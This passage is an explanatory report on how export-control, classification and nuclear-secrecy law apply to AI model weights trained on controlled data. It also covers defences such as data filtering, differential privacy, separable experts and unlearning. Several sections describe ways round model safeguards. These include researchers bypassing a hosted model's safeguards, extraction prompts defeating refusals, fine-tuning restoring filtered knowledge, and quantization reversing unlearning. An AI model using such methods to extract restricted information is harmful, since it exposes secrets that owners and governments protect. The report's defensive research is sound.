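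The ITAR's exclusion for information in the "public domain" is narrower. The definition opens by covering published information that is generally accessible to the public, as quoted in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*. Just Security notes that the information must reach the public through listed channels, such as bookstores, libraries and certain university research.

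Sources disagree about whether information posted on the internet is in the public domain under ITAR. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes websites with no access controls, along with other public releases authorized by the US government. But Export Law Blog reported that the State Department had earlier refused to treat pictures on the internet as public domain because the definition didn't mention the internet. A contractor that posts defence data without approval therefore can't safely assume that putting the data online makes the disclosure legal.

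### Gun files and encrypted files

Publication does not always end control under the EAR. In 2013 the State Department told a Texas group, Defense Distributed, to take down files for a 3D-printable pistol. Years of litigation followed, and responsibility for many such files moved to the Commerce Department. In a 2021 Federal Register notice, BIS told people to apply to Commerce for licences after an appeals court's order took effect on 26 May.

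An exception to the publication rule now keeps certain gun files under export control even after someone posts them online. It applies only to files that are for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, and are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. A written description that a gunsmith has to interpret is not covered, because a machine cannot use it directly.

The EAR generally don't control published material, but BIS has written express exceptions for gun files and some encryption software. Weights resemble gun files in being more useful to a machine than to a human reader. But the gun-file exception covers only firearms, and a model that answers questions about turbine seals doesn't produce a seal. The exception also weakens the case for controlling published weights under the current EAR, because listing specific files implies that other published files are not controlled.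 BIS could write another exception for models trained on controlled data, but has not done so.

Encrypted files provide a better comparison for the contractor's claim that it published only numbers. Both sets of regulations let a company send unclassified controlled data abroad without a licence under certain conditions. Under eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, the data must stay encrypted with strong cryptography from sender to recipient, and no third party may receive the means to decrypt it. The sender also can't intentionally send it to certain countries or store it there. If the file meets these conditions, being able to access it in encrypted form does not count as a release.

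Data can fall under export controls even if it looks meaningless. An encrypted drawing looks as meaningless as a file of weights, yet regulators wrote a special exception so that transferring it would not count as an export. That exception works because outsiders can't read the drawing, whereas anyone who downloads published weights can run them with widely available software, without a key.

Decryption restores the exact drawing, while a model may give a wrong figure or none at all, so a damaged copy from which a recipient can recover a few pages is a closer match than an encrypted one. Under the EAR, any act that causes a release needs the same authorization as the release itself. If the temperature is still unpublished, someone who gives a foreign engineer the one prompt that extracts it might therefore need a licence, even if the engineer already has the weights.

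### The 2025 rule on model weights

The United States briefly had a rule aimed directly at weights, which applied based on how much computation went into training a model, regardless of what documents the model had learned from. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the control list for models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS used computation as a rough measure of capability. It worried that a terrorist group could gain lasting access to a powerful model from one stolen copy.

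The entry exempted published weights. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the moment. It also placed no new restrictions on hosted access.

Training the contractor's model would have taken less than 1% of the threshold number of operations, whether the fine-tuning documents were public recipes or missile designs. Pre-training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the fine-tuning added about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

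One technical note addressed distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. A student trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, mostly on answers from a closed teacher trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, would therefore have crossed the threshold, but publishing the student's weights would have exempted them.

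In May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements applied, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes this as a policy of non-enforcement, and the EAR text of April 2026 still contained the rule's provision on foreign-made weights.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 or making them available to any foreign person, even inside the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

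The government was worried about hacking. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, researchers at Amazon claimed to have found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 26 June the department let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, including a filter that it said blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time.

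The directive relied on a law about emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence, but neither establishes that using a hosted model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2016 *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* explains that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

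Mayer Brown says companies have long relied on three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests its sponsors doubted that BIS already had this power.

According to Harvard Law Review, the government will probably respond that access to a model amounts to release because users can distil the model by collecting its answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with considerable effort, and giving a foreign person object code in the United States is not a deemed export. This comparison doesn't help with users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. The stronger argument for those users is that they receive the model's answers, not the model itself.

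The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that individual answers are controlled technology. The theory fits the directive poorly, since the directive named the models and identified no controlled answers, but it fits the contractor better. If the contractor hosts its model and a customer in Brazil gets the curing temperature from it, a controlled figure has gone abroad, even if hosted access alone isn't a release. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone the weights probably is a release, so the dispute over hosting does little to help a company that publishes its weights.

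### Controlled data in ordinary models

The Law Reform Institute tested whether publicly available models can produce data controlled under the ITAR. According to Just Security, the institute's researchers worked with an expert who had analysed such questions for the State Department. They asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of defence articles, without trying to bypass any safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

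The test was a proof of concept and didn't measure how often this happens. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. The institute withheld the categories to avoid helping people get around the ITAR, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. "Likely" controlled is an expert's judgement, not an official decision.

The answers don't prove that the developers trained on controlled documents, since a model may combine public facts into something nobody has published. Just Security argues that such a combination can itself be controlled, and that sending it to one user doesn't publish it. On this view, a developer can't defend itself by showing that its training data contained no controlled information. If the contractor's base model already gave 187 °C to anyone who asked, the contractor could instead argue that the base model's release had made the figure public before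 the contractor did any training.

Just Security considers the company that develops and runs a hosted model to be the most likely exporter, even if a user tricks the model into answering. Its analysis does not cover open-weight models. If the weights are published, a recipient abroad may generate the answer on their own computer without further help from the contractor. The contractor's upload may then be the only act in the United States that the government can treat as an export.

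### The free-speech objection

A licence requirement for publication is a prior restraint, which US courts allow only in narrow circumstances. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required such protections to include a quick decision and prompt judicial review.

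One reply is that the government regulates what a file does, not what it expresses. The EAR treat encryption software this way, controlling it for its "functional capacity" and not for its informational value. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel rejected a similar argument and held that encryption source code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The panel emphasised that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. That argument is harder to make about billions of weights that nobody can read.

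But the government can't easily use the functional argument against the contractor, because if it objects to the weights for revealing a curing temperature, it is objecting to information. A threshold based on computation or hacking ability avoids this problem but would miss the contractor's model.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points to controls on conduct that apply even when a model is public. The EAR require US persons to get a licence before helping anyone develop or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, whatever technology they use. CSET argues that this raises no prior-restraint problem because the rule restricts a person's help, not the publication of software. Similarly, under the ITAR, a US engineer who helps a foreign company use the contractor's model to build a military engine may need authorization.

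These controls apply to Americans who assist someone, but not to a foreign engineer who downloads the weights and works alone. Khawam likewise argues that export controls on published models can work only at the right chokepoints, because the developer no longer controls the files.

### The contractor's release

Suppose the curing temperature is controlled, unclassified and easy to recover from the model. The rules would probably apply as follows:

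| What happens | If the EAR cover the temperature | If the ITAR cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer in the US office gets it from the model | Deemed export, which may need a licence | Release, which generally needs authorization |
| The contractor sends the weights privately to a partner abroad | Export, which may need a licence | Export, which generally needs authorization |
| The contractor posts the weights without restrictions | Probably published, and so outside the EAR | Probably a violation without government approval |
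| A stranger abroad downloads the weights and asks for it | Probably no licence needed | The data may still be controlled, but enforcement is difficult |

Under the EAR, the contractor may need a licence to send its model to one trusted partner but not to release it publicly, which is perverse. If the temperature is hard to recover from the model, the contractor has a stronger argument that it exported nothing, but a weaker argument that it published the temperature.

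The contractor trained one model on all the documents, so it can't apply the EAR rules to the dual-use ones and the ITAR rules to the rest. If one of the 2,000 documents contains ITAR data that can be recovered from the weights, the whole weights file could need the State Department's approval. The contractor could sort the documents first and train a separate model on those that fall under the EAR. It could also ask the two agencies to classify the finished model before release, but it would have to tell them what a recipient could extract from the weights, and a test that failed to extract restricted data would be only partial evidence.

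## Classified information and models trained on it

The published exclusion in the EAR covers only unclassified information, so posting a model online can't exempt any classified material it contains. If 50 of the contractor's 2,000 documents are marked Secret because they describe a military aircraft engine, the contractor has to ask whether its model's weights are classified too.

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most classified information in the United States. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which Congress regulates by statute. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which oversees classification from within the National Archives, still cited the order as the source of its authority in its March 2026 guidance on AI.

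### Levels and need to know

The order sets three levels based on the harm that officials expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. An authorized official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources, and the government must own it, control it or have had it produced. An official could classify the supplier's curing temperature if the supplier worked it out for the Air Force, but not just because it is valuable.

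To see a classified document, a person must have a security clearance and need that specific information to do government work. Agencies therefore divide their most sensitive material into compartments, and an analyst cleared for one may know nothing about another.

### Secrets in a new form

Original classification is the first decision to classify a piece of information, and derivative classification occurs when people later reuse it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures.

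Someone who paraphrases a classified fact, works it into another document or produces it "in new form" is classifying derivatively, and must mark the result to match its source. If an engineer copies 187 °C from a Secret sheet into an email, the email is also Secret.

There is a good case that the order's wording also covers weights trained on the sheet. The order defines information as knowledge or documentary material "regardless of its physical form or characteristics", and a document as recorded information in any medium. Neither definition requires a person to be able to read the record unaided. A magnetic tape of a Secret briefing is plainly Secret, even though nobody can read it without a machine. Weights also need a machine to read them, and anyone who downloads them can get one.

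The order defines access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, so a recipient who has the weights and never asks about the engine may still have access to the secret. Unauthorized disclosure includes a "communication or physical transfer" to someone not entitled to the information. That makes it harder for the contractor to argue, as it could in a trade-secret case, that it published only numbers.

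But the weights must contain something classified. If fine-tuning on the 50 documents taught the model only their layout, the weights contain no secret. A tape returns the whole briefing every time, while the model may give the right temperature in 8% of its answers. The order sets no threshold for how reliably a secret must be recoverable. A security officer would probably treat the file as Secret anyway, since failed extraction is weak evidence that nothing is there and the officer would be penalized for guessing wrong.

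Derived benefit fits the definition poorly, because a model that diagnoses engine faults better but reveals no classified fact doesn't obviously restate anything. An official could instead make an original decision to classify what the model reveals, since the order's list of subjects that can be classified includes the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems. For example, an adversary who learns that a model can spot a certain kind of submarine in satellite images may be able to infer what the satellites can see.

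Distillation doesn't remove the classification. A teacher model's answer that restates a Secret figure is Secret, and so is a student model that has learned the figure from the answer. The lack of a marking on the student is a weak defense for anyone who knew the source. The order does define classified information as "marked" when it is in documentary form, but cutting the stamp off a Secret page doesn't undo the decision to classify its contents. Someone several steps away who saw only an unlabelled set of synthetic answers has a much better excuse.

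### Public documents that add up to a secret

Unclassified facts can become classified when someone puts them together. The order calls this a compilation and allows classification if the combination reveals an association that would itself qualify as classified and that none of the items reveals alone. An aircraft's maintenance schedule, its spare-parts orders and a list of airfields might each be harmless but together show where the aircraft will be next month.

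Training combines information from across the training set. A blog post from Canisius, a university in Buffalo, gives the example of a model trained on reports of troop movements, sensor readings from the same area and dates, and technical documents about the sensor. Such a model could learn how the three are connected and infer facts that no human had considered.

Nobody could review every combination of documents in a collection in advance to see what it reveals. The contractor's 2,000 documents form about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three. Testing the trained model is more practical. Suppose a model trained only on the schedules and another trained only on the parts orders each answer about 10% of questions about the aircraft's location correctly. If a model trained on both answers 60% correctly, the combination reveals more about the location than either set does alone.

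A strong base model might do just as well if a user pasted both sets of documents into the prompt. In that case, training would add only convenience, and classifying the weights would protect very little while the documents stayed public.

The compilation rule, like the rest of the order, covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced. A company that trains a model on public web pages is therefore probably not covered, whatever the model can infer. The rule does cover an agency that trains on its own unclassified files, and a contractor working for that agency.

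Faster declassification could give adversaries more pieces of information to combine. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an AI system to help the Pentagon classify information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the system could become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher, agreed that automation could reduce overclassification but warned of an "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary works out a secret from data released piece by piece.

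### Nuclear weapons data

A private developer can face legal trouble over information about nuclear weapons in its model, even if it has never dealt with the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category called Restricted Data, which Congress created in 1946. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. No official has to classify the data first, and the government reads the Act as making it "born secret", whoever produces it.

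The government tested that reading in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and said he had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government replied that the article still contained Restricted Data.

Judge Robert Warren blocked publication with a preliminary injunction. He found that the article contained concepts not in the public realm. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. That September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information by another amateur, Charles Hansen. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, and the magazine published the article.

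A model that combined open physics papers into a working weapon concept would be doing roughly what Morland did. In the government's view, its answer would be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it, even if no training document contained Restricted Data.

The status of the weights is less clear. The Act makes it a crime to pass on items "involving or incorporating Restricted Data" with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe the data will be used that way. Weights that have memorized a bomb design incorporate it, but a model's ability to work one out when asked the right questions is more like a physicist's expertise than a document. In that case, a developer who had never seen the design would also have a reasonable defence on intent.

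*Progressive* is weak precedent for stopping a release of weights, because it was one trial judge's preliminary ruling. No higher court has decided whether the government can constitutionally apply the born-secret rule to people who never had access to secrets. Warren could also read the article and compare it with public sources, whereas a judge asked to block a model would have to rely on experts' attempts to extract information from it. How the case ended is probably a better guide, because an injunction against one publisher is useful only while nobody else has the information. A court could stop someone from uploading a model's weights, but it could do little once they were on 50,000 computers.

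### The Pentagon's training plan

A Pentagon plan that MIT Technology Review disclosed in March 2026 would deliberately produce model weights trained on classified data. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, companies would train in data centres accredited for classified projects, where a copy of a commercial model would be paired with classified data. A defence official expected this to make the models more accurate at some tasks.

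The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the Pentagon planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. Earlier contracts had covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data.

The department's ownership of the data doesn't settle who owns the trained weights. But a company couldn't take the weights just because it owns the original model, because the order protects information under government control or produced for the government, regardless of who owns the file.

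The harder problem arises inside the government, because if a single model learns from several compartments, every user queries the same weights. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond says, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." His example is an analst working on Iraq who could ask for the real names of American agents in an Asian country. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls it a Catch-22, since a model that has learned enough to be useful has also learned too much.

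Raymond now runs a company that sells an alternative, so he has a financial interest in the problem. But the extraction experiments support him, because refusals often fail and users inside an agency would have months to try different prompts. The agency could restrict the model to people cleared for every compartment, but there may be very few of them. Or it could train a separate model for each combination of compartments a user might hold. Eight compartments make 255 combinations, so this is impractical unless developers can build a model from separable components.

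Instead of training a model on classified documents, an agency can use retrieval. The documents stay in a secure library, and the system searches only the parts that the user may see. It passes the relevant passages to an ordinary model along with the question, and many such systems delete the session afterwards. The model's weights never change, so they contain no classified information to leak. However, the agency gives up whatever ability the model would have gained from training on the whole collection, including the connections between compartments that make training attractive.

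Most later announcements concern running models on sensitive material, which does not change the weights. In May 2026 eight companies signed agreements to deploy models on the department's classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026). *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AI cloud that the two firms announced in July, inside data centres accredited for compartmented intelligence. The military version of ChatGPT handles only unclassified work, and Fortune (2026) reports that its data will not be used for training. None of this shows that a company has trained a language model on classified data.

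### Marking a weight file

ISOO's March 2026 notice gives agencies guidance on using classified information with AI systems, under the existing order. The older marking rules already partly cover weights. Under *§ 2001.20* of the Code of Federal Regulations, markings must leave no doubt about the classified status of the information. An originator who can't attach markings must give holders written instructions for protecting the information.

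The contractor can easily write "Secret" in the file name and on the drive. It can also list the 50 source documents, as the order requires for material derived from several sources. But it can't comply with the rule that each classified document must show which portions are classified and which aren't, because no portion of the file corresponds to the engine.

The model's answers are a bigger problem. An engineer who copies one into a report has to mark it without knowing whether it came from a Secret document or a textbook. Marking every answer Secret is safe, but it would classify a lot of ordinary engineering and keep it from people who need it. Checking whether a model trained without the 50 documents gives the same answer would help, but it can't be decisive, because that model may have learned the fact from a leak, and leaked facts are still classified.

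### After a leak

Information stops being a trade secret once competitors generally know it, but classified information stays classified after a leak, because under section 1.1(c) of Obama's order an unauthorized disclosure never declassifies anything automatically. If the contractor publishes its model and the engine's details spread across aviation forums, the details remain Secret until an authorized official decides otherwise. The contractor's staff still couldn't discuss them openly, even though strangers could. Under the order, government employees and contractors can face sanctions, including loss of access, even for negligent disclosures. These sanctions are separate from the criminal laws summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023).

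Keeping leaked information classified makes more sense for a model than for a document everyone already has, where the rule can look absurd. A rival government that downloads the weights may find five plausible values for an engine setting and not know which is right. Officially declassifying one of them would reveal the answer. Even a demand that a website remove the file confirms that it contains something worth removing. Agencies may refuse to confirm or deny that requested records exist when their existence is itself classified, and they would probably want to say equally little about a leaked model.

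### Declassifying weights

Officials declassify information when its disclosure would no longer cause the harm that justified classifying it, and they must judge a record by its content, not its type. A weight file is therefore as eligible for eventual release as paper files are, though it is difficult to work out when it can be released.

Material derived from several sources takes the latest declassification date among them. If 49 of the contractor's Secret documents are due for declassification in 2036 and one in 2051, the weights stay classified until 2051. Information that would identify a human intelligence source, or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay classified for up to 75 years under the regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile. If one report in 1,000 is marked as containing such information, a training set of 2,000 reports chosen at random has an 86%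 chance of including at least one.

An agency can black out the sensitive lines in a paper file and release the rest, but it can't do that with weights. Downgrading has the same problem, since before moving weights from Top Secret to Secret, the agency must be confident that people cleared only for Secret can't extract anything classified higher. An official could rely on extraction tests, but those would have to account for better methods than the ones available at the time.

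A mistake would also be permanent. The order lets an agency reclassify information after an authorized release only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. An agency can sometimes recover a folder from a reading room, but not a published model.

Retraining avoids most of this. The agency declassifies the documents one at a time, as it does now, then trains a fresh copy of the base model on only the released ones. That copy was never trained on the documents that are still classified, so nobody has to prove that their contents are gone, but someone still has to check what the released documents reveal together. For a model the size of the contractor's, reviewing the documents would take far longer than retraining, and the Pentagon already has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages, according to a notice that Lawrence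 cites.

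## Reducing what released weights can reveal

The most reliable way for the contractor to protect a document is never to train on it. If the contractor still wants to benefit from training on the document, it can limit what the model learns from any one document, confine what the model learns to a removable part, try to erase that information afterwards, or restrict who gets the weights.

### Filtering the training data

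The contractor has to find the supplier's information before it can leave it out. Markings identify the original sheets, but the curing temperature also appears in test reports and emails. A search for "187" misses "368.6 °F" and "seven degrees above the usual setting". If the figure appears in 12 documents and a filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, it has only a 54% chance of catching all 12.

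Removing duplicates takes fewer resources and reduces how often the model trains on the same text. But *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) cites earlier findings that it only partly reduces memorization. Software that deletes exact copies leaves revised versions in place, and training for three passes repeats whatever remains.

The best evidence on filtering concerns hazardous science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from a training set of 550 billion tokens. They had a language model list suspicious terms from about 24,000 biology documents. About 92% of the documents in the training set contained fewer than two of those terms and were kept. A small classifier could then review the rest, and the whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the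 classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered text. On questions that did not show the alternative answers, these models did about as well as chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

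That resistance has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could continue longer. The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, further training that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, helped prevent this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

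A secret should be harder to restore to a model than public science. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used text that contained the missing knowledge, but a competitor who had such text about the seal would already have the secret. Fine-tuning on public turbine manuals might improve the model's guesses, but it can't recover a figure the model never learned.

The competitor might still be able to infer the sheet's contents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but less well for niche topics, and that models can piece together knowledge from harmless documents. If the contractor removes the sheet but keeps reports of seals that failed at 180 °C and 195 °C, a model could narrow down the answer. To prevent this, the contractor would have to remove those reports too.

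Filtering also removes the figure that the contractor's engineers wanted to look up. The contractor can solve this by publishing weights trained without the sheets and giving its own engineers the sheets through retrieval. The filtered model can still use supplied text, which was a weakness in the biology experiments but is useful here. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for hosted models, in which only trusted users can access sensitive databases.

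### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ by one record, and let *A* be a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

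Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely the record can make any outcome, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Lower values give stronger protection.

To do this, the developer calculates each example's effect on the weights separately, shrinks any effect above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total at every step. A single sheet can then change the weights only slightly, and the noise helps to hide that change. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that this takes much more memory and time than ordinary training. It also objects that the method protects against someone who holds the weights, when users of a hosted model see only outputs. That protection is right for a contractor that plans to publish its weights.

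A recipient also can't weaken the guarantee by compressing the model, training it further or doing anything else with it, provided they don't use the protected record.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the consequence for membership tests:

$$\text{true-positive rate}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring δ, the limits are:

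| ε | Largest share of training documents a test can find |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

With ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which rules out nothing. A real test might still do badly against such a model, but not because of the guarantee.

Che and colleagues prove a similar limit for extraction. An attacker's chance of success is at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times the chance of guessing the secret without the model, plus δ. With ε = 2, a random nine-digit number stays safe, because the chance rises from one in a billion to at most about one in 135 million. But if the curing temperature is one of 40 equally likely values, the chance of getting it in a single guess could rise from 2.5% to 18%. If the attacker can test five values in a workshop, a tighter version of the limit allows up to 88%. These are worst cases, but they show that the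 guarantee alone can't protect a short, guessable fact.

### Repeated secrets

The standard guarantee covers one record, but the supplier's temperature may appear in several. If it appears in *k* documents, removing them from the training set one at a time can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to *e*<sup>ε</sup> at each step, ignoring δ. Removing all *k* can change it by a factor of up to *e*<sup>*k*ε</sup>, so the documents together have a weaker guarantee, with *k*ε in place of ε. With ε = 2, four documents bring the total to 8, which puts almost no limit on membership tests.

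Che and colleagues show that this calculation is somewhat pessimistic. They work out the largest difference that *k* identical copies can make to any score between 0 and 1. For four copies at ε = 2, the largest difference is 0.982 rather than the 0.9993 given by simple multiplication, so the correction hardly helps the supplier.

The contractor could instead treat all documents containing the supplier's information as one record. It would have to find them all, as it would for filtering, and then add enough noise to hide the whole group. The model would probably learn little specific to the supplier's parts.

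### What privacy costs

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes the largest test of private training from scratch with published weights, a Google model with 1 billion weights and an ε of at most 2. The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate records. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, so a document that filled one sequence could have a combined ε of up to 14. In testing, the model reproduced much less training text than that number suggests. When Google prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages, it produced no exact or near-exact continuations, although every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had produced some.

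The loss of ability was large. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the similar-sized Gemma 3 scored 40%. Google compares VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

A private model may also make up facts it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked their claims against the real articles. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. VaultGemma did no better than a GPT-2 model trained before those articles existed.

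The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that didn't exist when its original training ended. On the AI articles, the results were:

| Model | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% |

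Private fine-tuning at ε = 8 therefore taught the model nothing measurable about these subjects. In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. With ordinary training, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes. With private training at ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

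This result probably matters more to the contractor than the worst-case limits do. A model trained with a strict ε is unlikely to learn the curing temperature, which protects the supplier but leaves the engineers without an answer. Differential privacy suits a contractor that wants the model to learn patterns common to hundreds of documents, such as how engineers trace a fault. Even then, 2,000 documents is a small collection for a method that works best with very large batches.

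Unlike Google, the contractor needs to make only fine-tuning private, because that is when its restricted documents enter the model. *VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning leaves the base model's training data exposed, but that data doesn't include the supplier's documents.

The contractor also has to implement the method correctly. Cebere and colleagues checked 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations of the privacy guarantees the libraries promised, including cases where the software underestimated how much one record could change a result. If a membership test beats the theoretical limit, something is wrong, but staying within the limit doesn't rule out errors. The US standards agency NIST gives guidance on judging such guarantees in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

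### Components that can be left out

A developer can instead keep each owner's data in a separate part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. The data owners train separately and never pool their documents. Each owner starts from the same public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it on private documents. The owner then hands over the expert and a list of numbers that helps the router identify suitable text.

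Adding experts for seven collections, including news, code and mathematics, raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Keeping the data apart lowered performance. In a smaller version with three such collections, the combined model scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together, with twice the computation, scored 51.5.

Deleting the news expert removes what the model learned from the news collection, because no other expert trained on it. In tests, the deletion made the model worse at writing news but barely changed its performance on unrelated tasks. An optional final step makes the separation slightly less complete. It adjusts the router using public documents chosen to resemble each private collection, and that choice could leave a faint trace of the private data.

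With this design, an agency with eight secret compartments could train eight experts instead of 255 models and load only the experts that match an analyst's clearances. But experts trained separately probably can't learn the connections between compartments that made joint training attractive. The contractor could similarly put its defence data in one expert and publish the model without that expert.

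If the contractor does publish the expert, the separation no longer protects the documents. Shi and colleagues tested this by prompting models with the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counting how often the output closely matched the original. The public model reproduced 0.1% of the documents, a model trained on the mathematics collection 1.6%, and the combined model 0.7%. A recipient could switch off the other experts, so the combined figure may understate the risk. The researchers advise owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy before sharing them.

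### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove information from a model that has already learned it. A typical method trains the model to predict the unwanted documents badly while keeping its predictions on other text accurate. The goal is to make the model behave as if it had never seen those documents, without retraining it from scratch.

These methods usually change the weights very little, to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. That makes them vulnerable to quantization, a common form of compression that rounds each weight to one of a few values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.31, both round to 0.3 and the change vanishes. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after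 compression to four bits per weight.

Newer unlearning methods are better at keeping forgotten information from returning when the weights are compressed. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at eight or four bits, though four-bit compression reduced the model's general ability. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) presents a method that reduces recovery by making the model's forgetting less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

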